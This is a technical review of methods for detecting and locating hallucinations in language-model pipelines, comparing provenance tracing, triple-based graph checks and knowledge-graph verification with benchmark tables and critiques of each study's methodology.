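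The news labels are uncertain. Four paid annotators and one author labeled the claims, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was 0.68 for claims that nobody marked as uncertain and 0.38 for the rest. The author's label decided 19% of the claims, in some cases because checking them required articles that the paid annotators didn't have. VeriTrail's 4.4-point lead over retrieval on news is therefore much less secure than its 14.9-point lead on books.

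### What it costs

VeriTrail calls a language model many times for each claim, although it reads only part of the graph. At *q* = 3 it checked an average of 47% of the nodes for books and 1% for news. These are the average costs per claim:

| Method | Books | News |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, *q* = 3 | $1.20 | $2.12 |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, *q* = 1 | $0.90 | $1.22 |
| VeriTrail with Gemini 2.5 Flash, *q* = 1 | $0.09 | $0.14 |
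| Retrieval with GPT-4o, 15 passages | $0.12 | $0.04 |
| Human annotation | $1.65 | $2.41 |

VeriTrail with GPT-4o costs less than human annotation but, at *q* = 3, ten times as much as retrieval on books and about fifty times as much on news. The gap with human annotation is smaller than it looks, because the $2.41 paid for labels from four annotators, or about $0.60 per label, though each annotator had only the nine or ten most relevant articles to search. The case for VeriTrail is stronger with cheaper models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it still outperformed the direct checkers, at roughly the cost of retrieval with GPT-4o on books.

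### How much of the gain comes from tracing

Unlike the retrieval method, VeriTrail traces claims back through the intermediate texts and has a language model choose the evidence. Retrieval chooses passages by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. To separate the effects of these two differences, Metropolitansky and Larson built a hybrid that traces claims back through the graph but uses embeddings to choose the evidence. They tested it on six books and seven news questions, with *q* = 1 for VeriTrail. The table gives the best macro F1 for each method.

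| Method | Walks back? | Evidence chosen by | Books | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail | Yes | Language model | 69.2% | 81.2% |
| Hybrid | Yes | Embeddings | 61.5% | 77.7% |
| Retrieval | No | Embeddings | 66.6% | 72.2% |

Tracing with embeddings scored 5.5 points higher than plain retrieval on news but 5.1 points lower on books. Having a language model choose the evidence improved both results. The loss on books depends partly on the measure used. The hybrid caught 83.9% of the unsupported claims there, compared with 64.5% for retrieval, and had higher balanced accuracy (75.4% against 72.7%), but it wrongly flagged many more supported claims.

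The experiment lacks a fourth method, in which a language model selects sentences directly from the source without tracing. Running this method on 1,479 articles would be expensive, but a book in FABLES+ has only a few dozen passages. Without this comparison, it isn't clear that intermediate texts help detect errors in book summaries.

When Metropolitansky and Larson replaced their detailed verdict prompt with a short true-or-false question, VeriTrail's macro F1 on a subset of the news claims fell from 81.0% to 70.4%. Retrieval also did worse with the short prompt.

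All the models in these experiments date from spring 2025 or earlier, which matters most for the two that read the whole source. GPT-4.1 Mini caught less than a fifth of the unsupported claims about books, and a model from late 2026 might do much better. That would weaken the case for using tracing to detect errors, but it would not help anyone find the step that caused them.

### What VeriTrail gets wrong

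Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 60 of VeriTrail's mistakes on each dataset. When VeriTrail approved unsupported claims, the model had usually drawn an invalid inference or ignored part of the claim. It accepted a claim that a character was eager to reunite with "her husband Harry" because the evidence showed that she looked forward to the reunion, although it didn't show that they were married. It also accepted a claim that NATO had supplied weapons to Ukraine when the evidence showed only that member states had. On the news dataset, it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the evidence, such as the fact that Alphabet is a technology giant.

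False alarms had more varied causes. VeriTrail rejected a correct claim about Nike's sales in North America because the sentence it selected referred only to a "region", and the heading that identified the region was several lines above. It also rejected the claim that the novel *Weyward* tells the interconnected stories of three women, because the connections are subtle and spread across the book. Tracing can help with scattered evidence if an intermediate text has already gathered it, but here the selection step would have had to find many small hints by itself.

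### Whether it finds the right step

Metropolitansky and Larson took the unsupported claims that VeriTrail caught and counted how often it assigned the error to each stage. In GraphRAG, 41% of the errors appeared to enter in the community reports, 22% in the final answer and 15% in the first extraction of entities and relationships. In the book summaries, 47% appeared to enter when the model combined passage summaries into longer ones, 32% in the final summary and 20% in the passage summaries. A developer could use these figures to decide which prompt to fix first.

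Nobody checked these stages against human judgment, however. The annotators labeled only whether the final claims were supported. Metropolitansky and Larson instead compared versions of VeriTrail that used different models and settings, and found similar distributions of errors across stages. Two versions could produce the same distribution while disagreeing about individual claims, and all of them could share a bias. For example, if the verifier wrongly accepts a claim at one stage, the rule places the error too close to the source. The 95% confidence interval reported for the 41% figure, 36% to 45%, is also too narrow. It is about as wide as several hundred independent claims would give, but the count comes from running 15 versions on the same few dozen claims.

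In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately errors could be located on a related task, using human-reviewed labels. They collected 2,790 runs of agents that research a question through many searches and intermediate conclusions. Language models flagged likely harmful errors in each run, and human experts corrected those labels. The resulting benchmark, TELBench, contains 1,000 of these runs, each with about 12 segments.

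Their method, DRIFT, lists the claims that an agent relied on, along with where it introduced each one and which later segments reuse it. It then checks each claim against the evidence in the log and marks the segments that depend on unsupported claims. The table compares DRIFT with simply asking the same model to find the errors, and gives the range across four models.

| Measure | Direct prompt | DRIFT |
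|---|---|---|
| F1 for erroneous segments | 21.9–33.9% | 48.4–54.9% |
| First error correctly located | 10.3–15.7% | 19.9–24.1% |
| First error correctly located, hard runs | 1.8–8.5% | 7.3–12.0% |

Following claims through the log clearly helps, but it still misses the first error at least three times out of four. Picking one of 12 segments at random would be right about 8% of the time, so DRIFT is close to guessing on hard runs. It had less information than VeriTrail, because the logs show the order of the segments but not exactly which text went into each one. The results don't measure VeriTrail's accuracy, but they are a good reason to treat its error stages as leads to investigate.

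Wang and colleagues also found errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended in a correct answer. Checking only the final answer would miss these errors, even though the same faulty step might produce a wrong answer next time.

### Passing the record along with the claim

VeriTrail examines a process after it has finished. A system could also attach a record of support to each claim while the process is running, so that later steps can use it. How useful this is depends partly on whether errors grow as models pass text to one another, and the evidence on that conflicts.

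Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had chains of two or three models write about subjects such as black holes and the Roman Empire. Over three models, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. This score combines similarity to reference facts with a language model's judgment, and lower is better. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

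Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that unsupported content grew as models passed a claim along a chain. They used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. Each chain had five steps, and at each step a model had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next without any new evidence. They then split the output into small factual units and measured the share that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supported. In chains that used the same model five times, this share rose from 20.7% after the first step to 31.1% after the fifth. In a chain of five different models, it rose from 6.0% to 59.0%.

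A difference in design may explain the conflict. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues built, every model received the original question and all earlier outputs. Cao and Dou's models received only the text from the previous step, so they could not detect what earlier models had changed.

Cao and Dou's remedy is to send a structured record instead of plain text. The record contains the claim, whether anything supports it, its source, the evidence and the history of its transmission. Each model must return the record in the same format. The table shows the results after the fifth step. "Same meaning" means an entailment model found that the output and the original claim imply each other.

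| | Same model, text only | Same model, with record | Different models, text only | Different models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Contradicts original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Unsupported share | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |
| Record intact | n/a | 91.45% | n/a | 99.93% |

These are large improvements, but much of the effect may come from copying. The structured prompt gives the model a claim and asks the model to return it, and the easiest way to comply is to repeat it. In the chain of different models, the first three returned text whose measured distance in meaning from the original was 0.000. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the framework separately, so it's unclear whether the information about support matters or whether the format alone would be enough. Copying is fine for relaying a claim, but most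 intermediate steps in real systems have to condense or combine what they receive.

The framework also doesn't verify or block claims. An unsupported claim still reaches the end of the chain, but with a label that a person or a later model can act on. That label is only useful if it survives, and in the fourth step of the mixed chain, Mistral 7B returned the record intact only 64.60% of the time. The 99.93% for the next step covers only what the last model received, so it doesn't mean the record survived the whole chain. Mistral always came fourth, so it's unclear whether the model or its position caused the drop. Either way, it seems safer to store the record with ordinary software, as VeriTrail does with its graph and sentence IDs.

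*VeriGraph* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that learns to build a graph of its evidence as it works. Prompting a model to write such a graph made its claims easier to trace to evidence, but training worked better. Without complete examples of solved tasks in its training, the agent still scored 95.01 for linking its claims to evidence, but its score on TableBench, a set of questions about tables, fell from 73.58 to 6.22.

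## The case for turning answer and source into graphs

VeriTrail's provenance graph links whole texts. Other detectors use a language model to extract triples from a text and build these into a graph of the statements inside it.

Each triple names its entities, so a verifier doesn't have to work out what "it" refers to. When a triple fails verification, the user can see which fact is wrong. A graph can also bring together facts that are far apart in the text. In the 300-page history of the clinic, for example, the dates of the opening and the move would both attach to the node "clinic".

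### Triples from the answer only

Sansford, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *GraphEval*, convert only the answer. A language model lists the entities in it, merges different expressions for the same entity, and writes the relations between entities as triples. An entailment model then compares each triple *t* with the source text and estimates *p*(*t*), the probability that the source doesn't support it. GraphEval flags the answer if

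max over all *t* of *p*(*t*) > 0.5

and returns every triple above the threshold. This is cheap, because the language model reads only the answer, which is usually much shorter than the source. Despite its name, GraphEval makes no use of the connections in the graph. It checks every triple separately, so it is really a way of splitting an answer into claims.

The tests used three entailment models and three sets of human-labeled news summaries. The baseline applied each model to the whole summary at once. The table gives balanced accuracy without GraphEval, then with it.

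| Entailment model | SummEval (63 words on average) | QAGS-C (49 words) | QAGS-X (18 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.0 → 71.5 | 63.5 → 72.2 | 75.5 → 75.2 |
| TRUE | 61.3 → 72.4 | 61.8 → 71.7 | 72.6 → 73.9 |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9 → 79.2 | 75.6 → 78.1 | 79.0 → 79.6 |

The average gain is 6.2 points, with a standard error of 1.3. This weights each dataset by size, and 1,600 of the 2,074 summaries come from SummEval. Weighting the datasets equally gives a gain of 4.8 points. On the 18-word summaries, the gain is only about half a point. Sansford and colleagues suggest that such short texts rarely contain several facts to separate, and that converting them to triples may lose some meaning.

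### How much the triple format matters

GraphEval checks a summary in pieces, while the baseline checks it whole, so any method of splitting might have produced a similar gain. The missing control would be to split each summary into plain sentences, replace the pronouns with names, and give those sentences to the same entailment model.

The threshold may also matter, since splitting makes a detector stricter. If 0.5 was too lenient for the entailment models, lowering the threshold for whole summaries might also have helped.

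Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment closer to this control in *RefChecker*. They split each of 2,100 model responses into pieces in four different ways and had seven verifiers label each piece as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. They marked a whole response as bad if any piece was bad. The table shows the average change in macro F1 compared with checking whole responses.

| Unit checked | Change in macro F1 |
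|---|---|
| Sentences | +5 |
| Short phrases within sentences | +1.5 |
| Triples | about +10 |

Plain sentences gave about half the gain that triples did, so splitting explains much of the improvement but perhaps not all of it. But the comparison probably favors triples, because the annotators judged triples that a model had extracted from the responses. If the extraction dropped an error, the reference labels would lack it too.

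### Repairing the faulty triple

A flagged triple also shows exactly what to correct. In GraphCorrect, an extension of GraphEval, a language model first rewrites the triple to agree with the source. In a separate step, it replaces the old information in the answer with the new. The model never sees the full source and the full answer together, which should make it less likely to rewrite other parts of the answer.

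GraphCorrect's summaries stayed closer to the originals than those from a single prompt asking the model to fix the summary. Their word overlap with the originals, measured by ROUGE-1, was between 0.80 and 0.92, compared with 0.64 to 0.84 for the single prompt. On the two datasets with longer summaries, GraphCorrect appeared to correct 54% to 60% of the hallucinations, while the single prompt appeared to correct 39% to 53%. On the 18-word summaries, the single prompt did better with two of the three entailment models.

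GraphEval both detected the errors and evaluated the repairs, so a rewrite that still contains an error counts as a correction if GraphEval misses it. Sansford and colleagues acknowledge that people should check the results.

### Giving a model the graph as well as the text

In *GraphCheck*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) turn both the claim and the source into graphs but also keep the original texts. They want a model to notice relations that span several sentences without checking each fact in a separate call.

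A graph neural network, which is a network that passes information along the edges of a graph, first turns each graph into a vector. Every entity *i* starts with a vector *v*ᵢ that represents its name, and every relation from *j* to *i* has a vector *e*ⱼᵢ. Each layer *l* updates the entities using messages from their neighbors, the set *N*(*i*):

*v*ᵢ^(*l* + 1) = UPDATE(*v*ᵢ^*l*, Σ over *j* in *N*(*i*) of MESSAGE(*v*ⱼ^*l*, *e*ⱼᵢ))

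After one layer, an entity's vector contains information from its immediate neighbors. After two, it also contains information from their neighbors. When the last layer *L* is done, the network adds up the entity vectors to represent the whole graph:

*h* = READOUT({*v*ᵢ^*L*})

Another small network converts the vectors for the claim graph and the source graph into a form the language model can take as input. The model receives these two vectors, *h*_C and *h*_D, together with the ordinary text *h*_t:

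*y* = LLM(*h*_C, *h*_D, *h*_t)

The output *y* is "support" or "unsupport". The language model's weights stay frozen, and training changes only the parts that produce the graph vectors. The training set consists of 14,000 synthetic examples based on MiniCheck's training data.

| System | Average balanced accuracy, seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no graph | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with GraphCheck | 71.1% |
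| Qwen2.5 72B, no graph | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B with GraphCheck | 70.7% |
| GraphEval | 65.1% |
| MiniCheck | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no graph | 73.6% |

GraphCheck raises Llama's average by 5.8 points and Qwen's by 7.1, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still does better without a graph. Chen and colleagues put the cost of checking the 3,702 claims in ExpertQA at under $1 with GraphCheck and $7.20 with Claude, but they count only one model call per claim, which leaves out the calls that extract the triples.

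GraphCheck also explains its verdicts less clearly than GraphEval does. It can show how much weight the graph network gave each relation. In one medical example, a heavily weighted triple relevant to the claim recorded that the epidemiologist Erica Pan had recommended pausing a vaccine. But these weights don't show which fact failed the check, and the language model may have based its verdict on the text instead.

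### Whether the graph or the training helps

The systems that scored 65.3% and 71.1% differ in two ways, because plain Llama had neither the graph nor the training. The ablations vary the amount of training data, the type of graph network and the way it encodes relations, but none removes the graph while keeping the training. A suitable control would train the same kind of input vectors on the same examples, with the graphs empty or shuffled.

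Training may account for a good part of the gain. Chen and colleagues describe the graph vectors as a "soft prompt", and trained vectors of this kind can improve a frozen model without containing a graph, for instance by adjusting how strictly it judges. Such calibration could have helped plain Llama a lot, since it scored only 53.5% on one news benchmark where guessing would give 50%. MiniCheck, a much smaller model trained on the same kind of examples, also beat plain Llama on average without using a graph.

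A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the graph. It gave the extracted triples to a GraphRAG system that used GPT-4o, with no additional training. GPT-4o's average rose from 70.1% to 70.6%. The individual benchmarks changed much more than that:

| Benchmark | Words in source | Llama, plain → GraphCheck | GPT-4o, plain → GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 500 | 53.5 → 62.4 | 66.8 → 60.4 |
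| ExpertQA | 432 | 54.3 → 60.3 | 58.3 → 60.7 |
| SummEval | 359 | 57.6 → 67.3 | 76.3 → 68.2 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 324 | 60.1 → 72.9 | 76.4 → 70.0 |
| SciFact | 249 | 85.7 → 89.4 | 83.2 → 88.2 |
| PubHealth | 77 | 76.9 → 73.6 | 67.0 → 74.2 |
| COVID-Fact | 72 | 69.0 → 71.5 | 62.6 → 72.7 |

Chen and colleagues argue that graphs matter most for long texts, and GraphCheck's gains fit this. With GraphRAG, GPT-4o showed nearly the opposite pattern, losing six to eight points on the three sets of news summaries and gaining most on the shortest sources. This isn't a clean test either, because GraphRAG isn't designed for fact-checking and answers from the triples it retrieves. But the result doesn't support the idea that adding a graph is what helps with longer texts. "Long" is also relative here, since sources average no more than 500 words in any of the datasets.

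A smaller problem is that the reported Llama scores on the four general benchmarks come from whichever of two graph networks did better on each one. Using the same network for all four would lower the average from 65.7% to 64.6%, still far above plain Llama's 56.4%.

### Matching the answer's graph to the source's

Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, compare the graphs directly. They work at the consultancy Devoteam and designed their method for legal RAG systems, where confusing two parties to a contract can be a serious error. HalluGraph extracts graphs from the answer (*a*), the retrieved context (*c*) and the user's question (*q*). Let *V* be the entities in a graph and *E* its relations. Entity grounding is the share of the answer's entities that also appear in the context or the question:

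EG = |{*v* in *V*_a : *v* matches an entity in *V*_c ∪ *V*_q}| / |*V*_a|

Relation preservation is the corresponding share of relations:

RP = |{*e* in *E*_a : *e* matches a relation in *E*_c ∪ *E*_q}| / |*E*_a|

Two relations match if they connect the same entities and have compatible labels. The overall score is

CFI = α · EG + (1 − α) · RP

where α is typically about 0.7. If the extractor finds no relations in the answer, HalluGraph leaves out RP.

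The legal test set contains 1,100 questions and answers based on 25 leases and 25 appellate opinions. Noël and colleagues made the wrong answers by swapping entities, such as "Parkview Realty Inc." for "Westfield Properties LLC", or by adding logical contradictions, such as inconsistent calculations. HalluGraph had an average AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for an entailment model. Nearly all of this lead came from the case-law questions, where HalluGraph scored 0.84 and the entailment model scored 0.69. On the contract questions, they scored 0.94 and 0.92.

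Entity grounding alone reached 0.87 and relation preservation alone 0.65. Most of the performance therefore comes from checking whether names, dates and amounts appear in the source, which doesn't require a graph. The test suits this approach because an invented company name is unlikely to appear in the original lease. If an answer swaps the tenant and the landlord, every entity is still in the source, so entity grounding stays at 1 and only relation preservation, the weaker measure, can detect the error. Noël and colleagues give this swap as an example of a potentially catastrophic error.

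On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with much shorter texts, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The texts averaged about six entities and 85 words, compared with more than 500 words for the legal documents. More than 70% of the TruthfulQA texts produced empty or nearly empty graphs.

### When every triple matches

Noël and colleagues prove that if the answer's graph fits inside the combined graph of context and question, with all labels preserved, EG and RP both equal 1. They conclude that such an answer is "provably grounded". The clinic example shows a flaw in this conclusion.

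The answer was, "The clinic, which opened in Leeds in 2015, is directed by Dr Rao." Its entities are the clinic, Leeds, 2015 and Dr Rao, and all four appear in the source, so EG = 1. If the extractor distinguishes "opened in place" from "moved to", two of the three relations match:

CFI = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9

The score drops a little, and the threshold determines whether HalluGraph flags the answer. But an extractor could instead turn both "opened in Leeds" and "moved to Leeds" into (clinic, located in, Leeds). Every triple then matches and the score is 1, although nothing in the source supports the claim that the clinic opened in Leeds.

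More precise relations don't solve the problem. Suppose the source adds that the clinic moved to Bradford in 2021, and the answer is "The clinic moved to Bradford in 2019." The answer yields (clinic, moved to, Bradford) and (clinic, moved in, 2019). Both triples are true and appear in the source graph, where 2019 is the year of the move to Leeds, so the false claim again scores 1.

*Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of the same kind. The sentence "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity" yields one triple about Einstein proposing relativity and another about him winning the prize. Both triples are true, but he didn't win the prize for relativity.

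Counting the question as evidence creates another gap, though it is sensible because answers often repeat names from the question. Suppose a user asks, "When did Dr Patel open the clinic?", the model replies, "Dr Patel opened the clinic in 2015," and the source never mentions a Dr Patel. The answer still scores 1, because the question supplies (Dr Patel, opened, clinic) and the source supplies the year.

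The proof is valid as a statement about the scores and follows almost directly from their definitions. For it to show that an answer is grounded, the graphs would have to preserve everything in the texts that affects the claim, and the question would have to contain no false assumptions.

### Comparing whole neighborhoods

A detector could try to catch wrong combinations by comparing larger parts of the graphs. *KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) does this with a graph kernel, a function that measures how similar two graphs are in structure. A language model extracts both graphs. A program then keeps only the source triple closest in meaning to each answer triple. It also groups similar labels, so that "Paris" and "capital of France" count as the same.

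The kernel then works in rounds. In each round, it gives every node a new label that combines the node's old label with those of its neighbors. After five rounds, φ(*G*) lists how often each label occurred in graph *G*. The similarity of the two graphs is the inner product

*k*(*G*₁, *G*₂) = ⟨φ(*G*₁), φ(*G*₂)⟩

scaled to lie between 0 and 1. KEA Explain flags the answer if this value falls below a threshold.

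The kernel can detect differences in how triples connect, but the selection step limits how much this helps. In the Bradford example, the closest source triples are exact copies of the answer's two triples. The program keeps those and discards the triples that would show the answer's date is wrong, so the kernel compares two identical graphs.

KEA Explain's balanced accuracy was 76.1% on SummEval and 71.1% on QAGS-C. Haskins and Adams note that its average beats four of the six systems in the GraphEval paper, counting the plain entailment models. But they chose the thresholds, 0.15 and 0.5, to maximize balanced accuracy on the test sets themselves. They also count a SummEval summary as hallucinated if its consistency rating is below 4, whereas GraphEval uses any rating below 5, so the two papers' SummEval scores aren't comparable. On SummEval, only 27.6% of the summaries that KEA Explain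 flagged were hallucinated.

KEA Explain can also compare an answer with Wikidata, an existing knowledge graph. On WikiBio, a set of GPT-3 biographies in which 73% of the sentences contain errors, this version had an F1 of 84.1%, slightly below the 84.4% that flagging every sentence would have given.

Its more distinctive feature is that it explains errors. The program looks for pairs of triples that agree on two elements and differ on the third, and a language model describes the difference in prose. One summary said that the cricketer Ben Stokes broke his neck, and the explanation correctly said that he broke his wrist punching a locker. Haskins and Adams rated 20 such explanations on a five-point scale. The average was 4.85 for the least accurate group of summaries and 3.15 for the group with the mildest errors, where a reader is most likely to need help.

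### Comparing answers with one another

Two related methods use triples but don't compare them with a source. They ask the model the same question several times and treat a fact as doubtful if it doesn't recur. This can reveal guesses, but an error that the model makes every time looks reliable, and a fact that recurs may still be missing from the document the user supplied.

Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, extract a graph from the first answer and one from each further answer *s* in a set *S*. The simplest score for a fact *f* is the share of further answers that lack it:

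*H*(*f*) = 1 − (number of *s* in *S* whose graph contains *f*) / |*S*|

They also had a language model judge whether each graph supports the fact, and whether the plain text of each answer does, to compare graphs and text directly. The table gives each method's area under the precision–recall curve for finding sentences with errors. It includes SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that compares whole sentences with the sampled texts.

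| Method | WikiBio | FavaMultiSamples |
|---|---|---|
| Triple against graphs, exact match | 88.5% | 48.5% |
| Triple against graphs, judged by a model | 91.8% | 40.6% |
| Triple against plain text, judged by a model | 92.5% | 42.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT, sentence against plain text | 93.6% | 46.9% |
| Random guessing | 73.0% | 21.7% |

With a model as the judge, plain text is slightly better than graphs on both datasets. Exact matching between graphs is the worst method on biographies but the best on FavaMultiSamples, which covers more varied topics, so neither format is consistently better.

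The triples were more useful for correction. When GPT-4o corrected biographies from memory, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspect triples raised it to 31%, a relative gain of 35.5% over no list. Pointing to the exact fact seems to help, though most sentences were still wrong.

Fang and colleagues designed GCA to catch wrong combinations such as the one about Einstein. Like GraphCheck, it uses a graph neural network to mix information from neighboring entities into each entity's vector. It then compares triples across answers. It also hides parts of each triple and tests whether a model can restore them. Removing the graph network lowered F1 from 55.4% to 52.8% on one dataset and from 90.7% to 83.7% on WikiBio.

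About 10.5% of the passages in these datasets contain an error in how facts combine. On a test set of such passages, GCA correctly classified 86.3%, compared with 68.2% for the best alternative. However, the F1 and accuracy figures are consistent only if every passage in the set is hallucinated, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. GCA may also have flagged some passages because of other errors in them. Sawczyn and colleagues declined to compare their method with GCA because Fang and colleagues had tuned six settings on the evaluation data.

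### What extraction leaves out

All these detectors depend on the extractor. In a human check of 30 responses for RefChecker, GPT-4 captured 92.2% of the claims and Claude 2 captured 94.5%. In a larger automatic evaluation, Mistral 7B captured only 68.2%, or 84.8% after additional training. If the extractor drops a false statement from the answer, the detector never checks it. A detector that compares two graphs may also reject a correct claim because the extractor missed the supporting fact in the source. GraphEval avoids this second problem because it leaves the source as text.

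Noël and colleagues saw the second problem in contracts with convoluted clauses, where the extractor missed entities and AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.85. GraphCheck keeps the text, but a poor graph can still cause errors. In one example, Llama 8B's source graph omitted that an exam was on a Saturday and why it was canceled, and GraphCheck then gave the wrong verdict. Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to measure the quality of such graphs at scale. *KGCQual* (2026), which proposes a measure, lists missing entities and undetected negation among the errors that carry over into later uses. An extractor that misses the "not" in a sentence produces a triple with the opposite meaning.

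Some of the loss is deliberate. A direct-extraction prompt in *SocraticKG* (2026) allows only short noun phrases as entities and has the model rewrite or skip anything that doesn't fit. Haskins and Adams instruct their extractor to skip less important details, even though a subtle error may lie in one of them. Their prompt also shows the model both texts and asks it to give similar triples the same wording. This makes the graphs easier to compare, but it could also remove the difference the detector is meant to find.

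Even a complete set of triples can leave out the conditions under which a fact is true. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. In medicine, a statement about a drug may be true only for patients who aren't pregnant. GraphEval's prompt deals with this partly by putting more detail into each triple, as in (Italy, had 3.6x times more cases of coronavirus than, China). An entailment model can read that triple as a sentence, but a detector that matches relation labels would need to find nearly the same long label in the source graph.

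Newer extractors add details to triples. *AutoOntic* (2026) attaches qualifiers such as dates and places, and *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) attaches conditions such as "during pregnancy". With a date qualifier, the source in the Bradford example would give (clinic, moved to, Bradford; date: 2021), and the answer's triple, dated 2019, would no longer match. The extractor has to attach the date in both texts. If it attaches the date only for the answer, a strict comparison will reject the claim even when the date is right.

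## The case for answering from a knowledge graph and checking against it

Many of the errors above arise when a model turns text into triples. A system that takes its facts from an existing knowledge graph, such as Wikidata, avoids that step. Each entity has its own identifier, so two people called John Smith stay separate. Each fact is an entry that someone can look up or correct. Suppose the graph contains (clinic, directed by, Dr Rao) and (Dr Rao, born in, Pune). If a system is asked where the clinic's director was born and answers "Pune", those two facts form a path from the question to the answer, and a reader can check each one.

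Wikidata is far too large to fit in a prompt, so the system uses RAG with triples instead of passages. It finds the entities in the question, retrieves a subgraph of facts around them, and gives these facts as text to a language model along with the question.

### How much the right facts help

In *MultiHal*, Lavrinovics, Hose and colleagues (2025) measured what a model gains from facts in a knowledge graph. They collected more than 31,000 questions from seven hallucination benchmarks, linked the entities in each question and its correct answer to Wikidata, and searched for paths of one or two facts between them. Many of the 140,000 paths they found were irrelevant, so they used GPT-4o Mini to narrow the set to at most ten per question and rate each remaining path from 1 to 5. They kept only paths rated 4 or 5, which left 25,905 paths for 7,095 questions, and translated everything into five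 more languages.

Three models then answered the questions with and without a path. Depending on the model and language, a path raised the average similarity between the model's answer and the correct one by 0.12 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The ICML 2026 version of *MultiHal* also reports gains of 0.16 to 0.36 for entailment and 0.29 to 0.42 for hallucination detection.

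Because the search started from the correct answers, these figures show how much the right path helps, not how likely a system is to find it. Fewer than a quarter of the questions ended up with a usable path, partly because Wikidata has gaps and partly because the entity-linking tool often picked irrelevant entities.

The gains also vary by subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash's similarity score rose from 0.32 to 0.71 on science and technology questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but fell from 0.65 to 0.17 on medical questions based on PubMed. The measure may exaggerate this fall, since it penalizes a short answer when the reference answer is long. GPT-4o Mini's score on the same medical questions hardly changed.

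### Wrong answers from the right facts

A model can have the relevant facts in its prompt and still get the answer wrong. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, had people label answers from three systems on three question sets. On average, 29.65% of the answers contained a hallucination.

In one question, the model had to name a business conference sponsored by the company PLS Inc. The subgraph listed several events that PLS sponsors and gave one of them, MarketMakers, the type "business conference". The model chose Dealmakers Expo instead, on the grounds that it "sounds like a business-focused event". It had read the sponsorship facts correctly but ignored the event type, which identified MarketMakers as the answer.

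A model can also answer from what it learned in training. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, suggest that triples make this more likely, because they state isolated facts without the context and repetition of ordinary prose. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, tested systems on graphs with missing facts. In one test, 30.5% of a system's correct answers were entities that no path in its graph reached. The model had apparently supplied these answers from memory, and the graph can't be used to verify them.

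### Classifying the proposed answer

Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *KG-Guard*, treat the answering model as a black box. Their detector needs only the question, the subgraph and the entities that the model proposed as answers. It works as follows:

1. A text encoder turns the question and the name of every entity and relation into vectors.
2. KG-Guard adds marks to each entity's vector that record whether the question mentions it and whether the model proposed it as an answer.
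3. It adds a node for the question and links it to the entities that the question mentions.
4. A graph neural network, like the one in GraphCheck, gives each proposed answer a vector *h* that reflects the facts around it.
5. A small classifier combines *h* with the question's vector *z* and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong:

*p* = σ(MLP([*h*, *z*]))

Here MLP is a small neural network that outputs one number, and σ converts that number to a probability.

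The tests used Llama-4-Scout's answers to three sets of questions. WebQSP contains real search queries, CWQ contains more complex questions built from them, and PUGG contains questions in Polish. The first two use the knowledge graph Freebase, and PUGG uses Wikidata. An answer counts as hallucinated if it isn't on the benchmark's list of correct answers. The table gives the F1 score for detecting hallucinated answers.

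| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| RoBERTa, a text model trained on the same labels | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten repeated answers | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Flagging every answer | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

Measured by F1, KG-Guard has a clear lead only on WebQSP. On the other two sets, CWQ and PUGG, more than 71% of the answers are wrong, so flagging every answer already gives an F1 of 83.5. But F1 understates KG-Guard's advantage on those sets. The area under its precision–recall curve is 94.2% on CWQ and 90.0% on PUGG, compared with about 72% for random guessing.

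KG-Guard also had an advantage over GPT-5-mini because it trained on labeled answers from the same system it later checked. Sawczyn and colleagues train a new detector for each combination of answering model, retrieval method and question-answering system, but checking an answer then takes little compute, because it needs one pass through a small network and no calls to a language model.

They then gave the flags back to Llama-4-Scout and asked it to revise its answers, up to five times.

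| | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1, before → after | 59.5 → 72.5 | 57.2 → 71.7 | 53.1 → 67.2 |
| Exactly correct, before → after | 42.8% → 60.4% | 51.1% → 68.8% | 45.3% → 62.3% |

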